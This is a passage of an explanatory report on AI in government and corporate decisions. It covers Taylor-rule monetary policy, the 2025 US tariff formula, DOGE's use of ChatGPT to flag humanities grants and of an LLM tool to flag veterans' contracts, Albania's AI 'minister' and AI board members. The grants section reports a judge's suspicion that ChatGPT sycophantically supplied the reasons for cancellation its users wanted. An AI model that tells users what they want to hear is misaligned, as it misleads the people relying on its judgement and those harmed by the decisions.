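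The problem comes from the freedom to decide again later, so it would arise even with competent, honest policymakers and better forecasts. This is the strongest argument against insisting on human judgement in monetary policy, because it gives a reason to prefer a mechanical procedure even to very good human judges.

Michl gives another example of discretion going wrong, though for a different reason, from the years before he became governor. Between 2013 and 2017 the Czech central bank deliberately weakened the currency to raise inflation. Interest rates stayed below inflation for more than ten years, and house prices rose by 110 per cent between 2016 and 2022. He blames these policies on an exaggerated fear of deflation.

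The best-known rule is one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

policy rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. With inflation at 3 per cent and no gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 3 + 0.5, or 5.5 per cent. When inflation rises, the rate rises by more, so that borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

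In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued for a rule for setting interest rates. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, had argued that productivity gains from AI would justify lower rates. The institute objected that credible estimates of those gains differ by a factor of about ten, and that the Fed had seen no chance of raising its rate earlier in the year but was now heading for a second rise. A rule that responds to actual inflation and unemployment needs no forecast of AI's effects, because if a productivity boom comes, it will appear in the data and the rate will follow.

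The drawback is that the rate will respond late, since a change takes a year or more to work. Someone also still has to choose the weights in a rule, such as Taylor's two coefficients of 0.5, which serve much the same purpose as λ. The output gap is also an estimate that economists revise for years afterwards. No major central bank follows such a formula automatically. Many governments instead gave the decision to an independent bank with a public inflation target, which limits the temptation and keeps some room for judgement.

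A published interest-rate rule has some properties that today's language models lack, and these matter in deciding whether society should bind its central bankers to a better rule that an AI has learned. A union negotiator can work out with a pocket calculator what the bank will do if inflation reaches 5 per cent, and a journalist can check afterwards whether it did. A legislator who thinks the rule is too hard on the unemployed can point to the coefficient she wants to change. Kydland and Prescott's argument depends on this predictability, because a commitment that people cannot check will not change what they expect. A commercial chatbot offers no such commitment, because it may answer differently tomorrow and its developer may replace it within months.

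A government could remove part of the difference by publishing a model in full, fixing the version and the input data, and switching off the random element in its answers. Anyone could then run it and see what it would do at 5 per cent inflation. They would still struggle to find out why, or whether it would do something bizarre at 5.1 per cent. If the inputs included news or speeches, people would also look for wording that would move the rate in their favour. And a fixed model could not learn from new events, though that ability was the main reason to prefer it to Taylor's one-line formula.

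A simple public rule is therefore compatible with human accountability in a way that an opaque model is not, because people make the decision in advance by setting the rule, understand each of its terms, and can defend or amend it.

### Accountability for the analysis

In June 2024 Cecilia Skingsley, a senior official at the Bank for International Settlements and a former Swedish central banker, said she could not see AI setting interest rates. BusinessLIVE's *Central banks 'must prepare for profound impact of AI'* (2024) reports two reasons, that AI models were untested and might invent facts, and that "we like to hold humans accountable".

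Mustacchi reports that the ECB has similarly stressed that humans must remain firmly in control. The bank describes accountability as the necessary counterpart to its independence. Its governing council is unelected, so the bank must explain its actions to citizens and their representatives, mainly through the European Parliament.

In an October 2026 post on The Loop, a political science blog, Mustacchi asks what exactly the humans control. A program that sorts millions of data points has little influence on policy, but one that produces forecasts, simulates scenarios or recommends options helps determine which risks the committee discusses. The members may hold every vote and still rely on evidence that none of them could reconstruct. The Bank of Japan's market reports may be an example, because an economist who edits an agent's draft can correct what is in it but may not notice what the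 agent left out.

She concludes that accountability must begin with the analysis and not only with the final vote. She does not want banks to publish every model. When AI plays a material part, she wants the institution to be able to reconstruct five things. Applied to an invented growth forecast, the record might look like this:

| What the record should show | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the system produced | Growth of 0.7 per cent this quarter |
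| Who reviewed it | The head of the forecasting team |
| What limitations the reviewers identified | No comparable energy shock in the training data |
| Whether anyone questioned or overrode it | Yes, lowered to 0.4 per cent because a car plant had closed |
| Who took responsibility for using it | The chief economist |

She argues from principle and gives no case in which a central bank's use of AI has already blurred responsibility. The problem is also older than AI. The Czech bank's DSGE model affected rate decisions for years, and few citizens could have explained how it worked. Her list would suit that model equally well. Michl's lecture supplies several of the entries on her list, such as what the model recommended and why the board rejected it, but he gave it after events had turned out well. A record made on the day of the decision would be more trustworthy, because nobody would yet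 know who was right.

After a few years, the bank could also use such records to check whether human review improves the forecasts, by comparing the machine's original forecasts with the versions its economists had changed. The Czech contest is a rough version of this test. If the changes made the forecasts worse, the bank should stop making them and have its economists work on questions that the machine cannot answer.

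Accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum, and Mustacchi does not say who would inspect the files. Members of the European Parliament can question the ECB's president, but few of them could judge whether a random forest had the right training data. One possible solution is to use independent reviewers, as the Czech bank did. In January 2024 it chose three outside teams to review how it analyses monetary policy, and it published the results in 2025. The main conclusion was that the bank should stop relying on a single core model. Reviewers with access to the kind of record Mustacchi describes could also tell a parliament how often the board had followed a machine's forecast, how often that had been the right decision, and which official had vouched for the forecast each time.

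## United States tariffs and grant cuts of 2025: a suspected and a documented use of chatbots

Mustacchi wanted central banks to be able to show afterwards what an AI had produced, who had checked it and who had taken responsibility for using it. Two United States government decisions in the spring of 2025 show why such a record matters. On 2 April President Donald Trump announced tariffs, or taxes on imports, on nearly every country. The rates came from a short formula that many people suspected a chatbot had written. In the same week, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. Court documents later confirmed that the staff had asked ChatGPT about most of the grants. DOGE also used a language model to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

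### The tariff formula

The government's trade office, the Office of the United States Trade Representative, published the formula with an explanation, which RegFollower reproduces. For each country, it gives the tariff that would bring American trade with that country into balance:

tariff = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports)

Epsilon (ε) is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent. The office set it at 4. Phi (φ) is the share of a tariff that feeds through into prices, which the office set at 0.25.

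Suppose the United States buys $100 million of goods from a country and sells it $40 million. A tariff of 10 per cent would raise prices by a quarter of that, or 2.5 per cent, and imports would fall by four times 2.5, or 10 per cent. To balance trade, imports have to fall by 60 per cent, from $100 million to $40 million, so the tariff has to be 60 per cent. The government then halved the result and set a minimum of 10 per cent, so this country would face a tariff of 30 per cent. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that the two Greek letters make no difference, since 4 times 0.25 is 1. The rate is half the trade deficit divided by imports.

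Trump called the tariffs reciprocal and described them as half of what other countries imposed on American goods through tariffs and other barriers. But the formula uses no data on either. The Tax Foundation, a research group, noted that the office's document is about balancing trade, yet the government seems to have used the same formula to estimate what other countries charge. Under this formula, a poor country that has no tariffs, sells vanilla to Americans and can afford few American goods would look heavily protectionist.

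LAist was less critical, calling the calculation rough but not wholly invented. Tariffs do raise prices, people then buy less, and the deficit narrows. In LAist's view, the formula's main weakness is that it uses the same numbers for bananas, oil and computers. In a passage that Astrid reproduces, the trade office also assumed that effects on exchange rates and the wider economy were small enough to ignore. That is a big assumption, because a country that loses sales may retaliate or buy less, and then American exports would not stay at $40 million.

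### The dispute over one number

Two days after the announcement, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) that the office had used the wrong value for φ, which should be about 0.945. The office had cited research by Alberto Cavallo of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who found that import prices rose by almost the full amount of a tariff, while the evidence on shop prices was more mixed. The office's ε measures how buyers respond to import prices, so φ has to be based on import prices too.

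With that correction, a 10 per cent tariff in the example raises import prices by 9.45 per cent and cuts imports by 37.8 per cent. A tariff of 15.9 per cent would then balance trade. Half of that is 7.9 per cent, so the 10 per cent minimum applies. The institute calculated that Lesotho's tariff would fall from 50 to 13.2 per cent and China's from 34 to 10, and that no country would pay more than 14 per cent.

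Cavallo said it was not clear that the office had used his findings properly, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025). A White House official defended the use of shop prices in a remark quoted in a second American Enterprise Institute post: "Nobody chooses between a BMW or a Chevy based on wholesale prices." This is a fair point about shoppers, but it does not justify the calculation. If imports fall by 37.8 per cent when shop prices rise by 2.5 per cent, ε for shop prices is about 15. Putting 15 and 0.25 into the formula gives roughly the same tariff as 4 and 0.945.

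The other number is open to dispute as well, and here a change would push tariffs up. The trade office's own text mentions recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run. In the example, the two disputed numbers give these results:

| ε | φ | Tariff that balances trade | After halving | After the 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 (as published) | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 10% |
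| 2 | 0.25 | 120% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 31.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The rates also depended on the choice of data. The National Taxpayers Union reports that the New York Times recalculated them with average trade figures for 2020 to 2024, instead of 2024 alone, and found that several countries' rates changed considerably. The group also notes that Iraq's rate was high because of its oil exports, although the tariffs exempted oil. The high rate therefore applied only to Iraq's other exports.

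### Did a chatbot write it?

After the announcement, people asked ChatGPT and other chatbots for a simple way to set tariffs that would balance trade, and got formulas similar to the government's. Some concluded that the government had also got its formula from a chatbot.

The match is weak evidence, because a person in a hurry could easily come up with the same idea. Anyone who wants to eliminate a deficit of 60 on imports of 100 may well start by dividing one by the other, and chatbots learned from text written by people who reason like this. Suppose someone thinks at first that there is a 20 per cent chance that officials used a chatbot. If a chatbot would produce this formula nine times in ten, and officials working without one would produce it six times in ten, the match should raise that estimate only to about 27 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

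The people who tried this also did so after the formula was in the news, so a chatbot with web access could have looked it up. A better test would use a model trained before April 2025, without web access, and ask the question in several ways. Even that test would only show what a chatbot might have suggested.

Officials credited the formula to people. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended it on television the next day and named the Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff Furman would largely replace with AI. The title of the American Enterprise Institute's second post said that no one would admit to creating the formula. Drafts and messages from the weeks before the announcement could show where it came from. If a chatbot did suggest it, the chatbot acted as an adviser, and officials still chose to halve the result, set a minimum and put the tariffs into force.

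### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds historical research, archives, museums and documentaries. Outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council normally assess each application before the chair decides. The agency rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations.

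In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". The endowment's staff reviewed four years of awards and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who later heard the case, wrote in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that both men were in their twenties and that neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before.

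Fox asked ChatGPT about each of the 1,162 grants that the agency's staff had rated not applicable. The American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by one side in the lawsuit, gives the prompt. Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer in less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no followed by a brief explanation, and not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". He did not define DEI, and he gave ChatGPT only the short project description from a spreadsheet, without the application or the experts' reviews.

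Fox and Cavanaugh later reviewed about 400 grants that neither the agency's staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If those were all the grants for which ChatGPT had answered no, it had answered yes for roughly 760, about two-thirds of the grants the staff had considered unrelated to DEI.

### Errors in the answers and errors in the question

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient texts attributed to Moses, on the grounds that the texts offered insight into Jewish thought. Fortune (2026) highlighted a cancelled grant of about $350,000 for a heating and air-conditioning system.

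The plastics answer is plainly wrong. It also ran well past 120 characters and contained a forbidden phrase, so ChatGPT was not reliably following even the simple parts of the prompt. Other answers were reasonable replies to a badly chosen question. Fox's list included a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. The prompt asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, and the film does because it relates to Black civil rights. The president's order, however, referred to grants that provide or advance DEI. A better model would probably have got the plastics project right and still answered yes about the documentary.

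Leaving DEI undefined also hid the rule Fox had in mind. He testified that he counted any grant about a particular minority group as DEI, and that the group could be defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. If he had written that into the prompt, any reader would have seen that it singled out grants by race and sex.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, but it is a guess. If Fox sent each description in a separate conversation, ChatGPT may have had no earlier requests from which to infer this. A vague question with a low threshold would produce many yes answers even without sycophancy.

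### Who reviewed the answers

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheet that listed grants for cancellation. The Miami Herald reports that neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, and that McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE's staff had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense. The two men were looking for grants to cancel, and Fox said he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, so this is not quite automation bias.

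On 1 April the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected in an email to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component. He did not know that the reasons came from ChatGPT. In the same email he acknowledged that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE's staff then sent out the termination letters from an outside email account, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The usual worry about human sign-off is that the person who signs has not thought about the decision, but McDonald had thought about it and disagreed.

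ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome less than the headlines suggest. According to the plaintiffs, DOGE presumed that the 400 or so grants ChatGPT did not flag were wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities, and it spared only about 40 grants in all. None of the flagged grants was eligible to be spared. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore reduced a grant's chance of cancellation from nearly 100 per cent to about 90. If the 760 grants with a "yes" had instead been left unflagged and survived at the same rate, about 75 more would have been saved. For most of the others, ChatGPT supplied a reason for cancellations that DOGE would have made anyway.

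Lack of time is a poor excuse. The president's order of 26 February gave agencies 30 days to review their grants, but the endowment's staff had already rated all the awards by hand and sent DOGE the results on 13 March. Fox used ChatGPT to reassess grants that people who knew the field had just cleared.

### Veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 hospitals and had some 76,000 contracts to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE there on 17 March 2025. He finished the first version of his contract-review tool the next day, using AI to write some of the code. The tool applied the label "MUNCHABLE" to contracts that the department could supposedly do without. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts the tool had flagged.

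The tool first had a language model extract details such as a contract's value, then had it judge whether the contract was munchable. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the opening instructions. They described the model as an assistant for analysing government contracts and classed computer systems "directly supporting patient care" as not munchable. Later instructions required it to flag services that staff could easily take over, but gave no information about which staff were available.

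In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or a few pages. OpenAI's current models could process more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department already had under contract.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those false values total more than $37 billion, so adding them up would have revealed the mistake. The correct figures were available in public databases. The model also flagged internet service for the department's offices because it was several steps removed from patient care.

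The model also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had found no information about the contract and flagged it on the grounds that nothing showed it was essential. As with the unflagged humanities grants, a lack of evidence counted in favour of cancelling. ProPublica also found that any clarifications added to the prompt because of past errors dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag, not those it had flagged wrongly.

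Lavingia admitted there were mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said department staff had corrected the false values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department's spokesman, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and he called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia also argued that nobody could have reviewed so many contracts by hand in the 30 days allowed. But at half an hour each, 76,000 contracts would take 38,000 hours, or about 240 of the department's nearly half a million employees working full time for a month.

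People seem to have stopped many of the proposed cancellations. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655, according to ProPublica. Even if the tool had flagged every one of those, about two-thirds of the contracts on its list would not have been cancelled by then. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancelled contracts from the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

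The quality of the review is harder to judge. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

### The ruling on the grants

Scholarly societies and writers sued over the humanities grants in May 2025. In July McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations. She noted in her order that other courts had already reinstated a few grants (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). She gave her final ruling on 7 May 2026.

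The government said the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and cut spending, and that McDonald had made the final decision. It argued that the case was a contract dispute and so belonged in a different court. It also tried to distance itself from the classifications by attributing them to ChatGPT.

McMahon rejected all of this. According to PBS, she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", and she wrote that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT". The law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) quotes her comparison with a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, whose excuse was that the devil had made her do it. Sidley concludes from the ruling that, in general, someone who chooses a tool for a task can't avoid responsibility by blaming the tool for the result.

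She found that the cancellations were unconstitutional because they punished grant holders for their viewpoints and discriminated by characteristics such as race and sex. She also found that Congress had given DOGE no authority over the grants. These findings didn't depend on ChatGPT's accuracy. If Fox had read every application and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, the cancellations would have been just as unlawful. The ruling therefore doesn't ban AI from grant review in general, and because it came from a trial court, it doesn't bind other judges.

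McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and permanently barred it from enforcing them, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The grants were worth more than $100 million, about half the agency's yearly budget, by Fortune's account. But The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reported that she did not order immediate payment. Grant holders may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to get the money. Some had taken unpaid leave for projects whose grant periods ended before she ruled.

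### Checking a formula and checking a verdict

Economists published a correction of the tariff formula within two days. They had the rule, its numbers and the trade data, so they could recalculate every country's rate whether a person or a chatbot had written the rule. A trade minister could also work out what would change her country's rate. In the example, if her country bought $80 million of American goods instead of $40 million, its tariff would fall from 30 to 10 per cent.

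A historian whose grant DOGE cancelled had no such rule to check. The letter said that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and did not mention ChatGPT. When the lawsuit began, the government handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned the use of AI. The prompts and answers became known only after McMahon found this set incomplete in December 2025 and the government produced about 3,700 more documents.

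Even with the prompt, nobody can tell which meaning of DEI ChatGPT applied, or whether it applied the same one to every grant. Running the prompt again may not help, since ChatGPT's answers vary and OpenAI keeps changing the model. The explanations were of some use, because McDonald could read them under oath and say that some made no sense, but 120 characters leave little room for a reason. If Fox had used a written definition, required ChatGPT to cite the passage it relied on and let grant holders reply, a reviewer could have checked each verdict against the definition.

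DOGE's prompt for the veterans' contracts was easier to examine because Lavingia had published a version of his code, with Musk's approval. Outside experts could identify instructions that were vague or biased towards cancelling contracts. They could not tell from the code why the department cancelled one flagged contract and kept another, because people made those decisions and the department did not publish their reasons.

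The critics could check the decision, but this gave them no power over it. The White House dismissed the American Enterprise Institute's correction, and later changes to the tariffs came mostly from negotiations and retaliation. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, a ruling that did not depend on the value of φ. USTR, the trade office, lists an order "Ending Certain Tariff Actions" and a temporary import surcharge under a different law, both from the same day.

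## An AI minister, AI board members and the law on who must answer

DOGE's staff used ChatGPT without telling the people affected, whereas Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicly announced an AI as a member of his new cabinet in September 2025. The AI, Diella ("sun"), is a chatbot with an animated figure in traditional Albanian dress. It began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en*. Rama put Diella in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services, and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

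### What Diella can decide

The title gave Diella no legal power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree of 15 September approved a 16-person cabinet that did not include Diella, and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Manila Bulletin (2025) had reported similar wording three days earlier, but attributed it to the decree that appointed Rama. In both accounts, Rama, an elected politician, answers for Diella.

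Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being, according to DW. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an AI minister therefore has no constitutional basis. The opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*. The decree gives Rama a good defence, because he can say that Diella isn't legally a minister, but he would then be conceding that Albania has no AI minister.

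On 18 September, during the parliamentary debate on his government's programme, Rama played a video of Diella. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar's argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The debate broke up within minutes amid shouting. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had debated an avatar instead of the programme. If he is right, Diella's first effect was to make it harder for parliament to question the government.

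Diella has had little to do with awarding contracts since then. In a study for European Movement Albania, a pro-EU organisation, Alba Brojka found that AKSHI apparently meant to buy a different AI system for procurement. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) calls the announcement political communication bordering on public relations. At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had raised no objection to them. He said the government was now ready to start building the system.

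Rama also presented evidence that procurement was improving. Only 23.5 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with an average of 32.3 per cent in the European Union. The new AI system can't have caused this, because nobody had built it. He did credit savings to a reform that moved tenders from ministries to a central purchasing body.

The planned system would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, help draft the specifications, calculate the maximum price and evaluate the bids. Anyone with an objection could have the process reviewed by hand. In this report's terms, the AI would decide many individual contracts, subject to appeal. The cabinet would still make strategic decisions, such as whether to build a motorway or a hospital.

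The decree assigns responsibility for Diella as a whole, but a company that loses a contract because of a software error needs to know which authority will correct the error. Brojka found that the 2024 amendments to the procurement law permit AI at several stages without naming an institution liable for its errors. Rama now describes the limits of AI much as his critics do. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that "no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility", and that every decision affecting the public needs a named person who can be called to answer, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported in Albanian.

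### The criminal case at AKSHI

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of favouring certain companies in the agency's tenders as part of a criminal group. They also accuse two businessmen of intimidating competitors into withdrawing their appeals. The accusations concern the tenders, not Diella's software. Karçanaj was under house arrest in March 2026, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*. By November she only had to report to the prosecutors, who had seized assets worth €40 million from her and four other people, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*, published that month, still described the case as an investigation.

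The alleged methods nevertheless help show what Diella could prevent. If officials write a tender so that only one company qualifies, an impartial program will pick that company. A program that scores bids also can't help a competitor who withdraws after a threat. An AI that drafts the specifications might do better, but Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders may learn to favour the companies that corrupt officials used to favour. That favouritism would then look more legitimate than before.

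People can at least face charges, though Albania also shows how politics can obstruct prosecutors. On 16 November 2026 prosecutors sent Rama's former deputy, Belinda Balluku, to trial in a separate case over rigged tenders worth about €400 million. In March, parliament had voted 82 to 47 against letting them arrest her, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial*. She and her co-defendants are presumed innocent.

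### AI in the boardroom

Companies began giving AI programs similar titles earlier. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL analysed data on life-science companies. According to *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024), a managing partner said it helped the board make more "logical decisions". VITAL was never legally a director, but the partners reportedly agreed not to invest in a company unless the program supported the investment, which gave it something close to a veto.

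International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, gave its AI the more modest title of non-voting board observer. IHC (2024) announced in February 2024 that the AI, called Aiden Insight, would attend board meetings to analyse data, assess risks and check compliance. It attended its first meeting on 6 May 2024, according to a company statement on Zawya. In a later statement on Zawya, IHC credited it with "executing strategic tasks" but gave no example. IHC wrote both statements, so they are weak evidence that the company's decisions improved.

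Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that it had introduced an AI called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and the board's documents since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI would vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

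The published account of SKAI's first meeting describes no vote. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The number of contracts reportedly rose from 414 to 7,227, while the number of producers fell from 516 to 497. If so, the average contract value fell by about nine-tenths in a year. That may be a misprint or a change in how the fund counts contracts, but a good director would have asked about it, and the account mentions no such question.

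It is also hard to see how SKAI is independent. An independent director is supposed to be free of ties to the company's managers and owners. The government, the fund's only shareholder, appointed SKAI, which runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. A human director might also owe her seat to the government, but the fund's managers couldn't rewrite her instructions between meetings, as they could with SKAI.

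| System | Announced role | Formal power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL (2014) | Board member | None in law, but a veto by agreement | Screening investments |
| Aiden Insight (2024) | Board observer | None | Analysis for board meetings |
| Diella (2025) | Minister | None, as the prime minister is responsible | Answering questions on a public website |
| SKAI (2025) | Independent director | A vote, of doubtful legality | Procurement figures at its first meeting |

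VITAL had the least advanced technology but probably the most influence, because people had agreed to be bound by its results. An AI's title is therefore a poor guide to how much a company has delegated to it.

SKAI's vote may cause trouble for the fund even if it never changes an outcome. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person to be a director. The fund replied to minority shareholders that a special law lets the government elect its board. Ospanov objects that this law determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes by post, since directors may not delegate their duties.

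These questions matter because the board decides on large borrowings and on buying stakes in other companies, and a shareholder or an absent director can challenge a decision that breaks the rules. Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part. In August 2026, the Samruk-Kazyna fund's list of directors, *Board of Directors*, still included SKAI.

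### Directors' duties in Delaware and Britain

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the company and requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI can't be a director of a Delaware company, whatever title the company gives it.

The same section does, however, protect a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects reliance on anyone else if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's expertise and that the company chose them with reasonable care. An AI model is not a person, so a director who relies directly on a chatbot may not have this protection. The directors have a much stronger claim to it if the finance chief uses a model, checks the work and presents it as her own report. The law thus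 gives boards a reason to have a competent person check a model's work and report to them.

Delaware's courts mostly judge how directors reached a decision, not how it turned out. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith and with adequate information unless the shareholders show otherwise. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known case in which shareholders did so, the state's supreme court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent. They had approved the company's sale in about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. The court ruled against them even though the price was well above the shares' market price. A board that approved a merger after reading a chatbot's summary would be in a similar position.

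Directors' own money is less at risk than this suggests. After the case, Delaware let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. That protection doesn't cover bad faith or disloyalty. Investors can also sue under other laws, as Zillow's investors did over what executives had told them.

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Other companies may serve as directors, but an AI system can't, because it is not a legal person. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may follow advice, but they must make the decision themselves. A board that resolved to do whatever a model recommended would almost certainly breach this duty.

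Directors do not breach section 173 if they act in a way the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders could therefore try to add a rule to the constitution requiring the board to follow a certain model. But the directors would still have their other duties, including reasonable care, so they could hardly carry out a recommendation they knew would ruin the company.

British law also holds directors responsible for what they delegate. After a single trader's losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified several of its former directors. The judge held that directors may delegate but must still supervise, and must know enough about the business to do so. Few directors can examine a language model's internal workings, but the Barings directors could have checked the size of the trader's positions and who was monitoring them without knowing what he was thinking.

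If a board is accustomed to acting on a human adviser's instructions, British law may treat the adviser as a "shadow director" with duties of their own, though professional advice alone is not enough. An AI cannot become a shadow director, so when a board follows a chatbot, the directors bear the responsibility alone.

### What a director who follows a model must be able to show

The Delaware Supreme Court set out how shareholders can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert in *Brehm v Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a Walt Disney executive's severance pay. They can show, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, lacked good faith or chose the expert carelessly. Courts have yet to work out how such tests apply to language models, but a careful director could prepare for each of them:

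| Test for relying on an expert | Record to keep when the adviser is a model |
|---|---|
| The directors actually relied on the advice | The model's version, the question, the documents supplied and the full answer, dated before the vote |
| They relied on it in good faith | Evidence that nobody reworded the question until the model supported a plan already chosen |
| They reasonably believed it was within the adviser's competence | Results on similar questions whose answers are now known |
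| The company chose the adviser with care | Who chose the model, what they tested and what they rejected |
| The directors did not miss an obvious problem | Their own objections, and how the board dealt with them |

The third test is the hardest to meet, because a company has made too few mergers to check a model's record on them. The best the company can do is divide the decision into parts. It might have good evidence that the model estimates a factory's running costs well, but no evidence that the model can judge whether two management teams will get along. The directors could then rely on the model for the costs and use their own judgement for the rest.

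A chief executive who steered a model towards a merger, as Andon Labs' staff steered Luna towards the dismissal, could fail the good-faith test. The chat log would be strong evidence for the shareholders, and deleting it would make the executive look worse.

These duties may one day push directors towards using AI, which the law does not forbid even though it requires directors to be human. A board that refuses to use AI to check the accounts of a company it wants to buy may look as careless as one that refuses to read them, if models become clearly better than people at spotting hidden debts.

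### Laws that protect individuals

Newer laws on AI mostly deal with a different problem from the one company law leaves open. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and the safety of power and water supplies. These duties will apply to the listed uses from December 2027.

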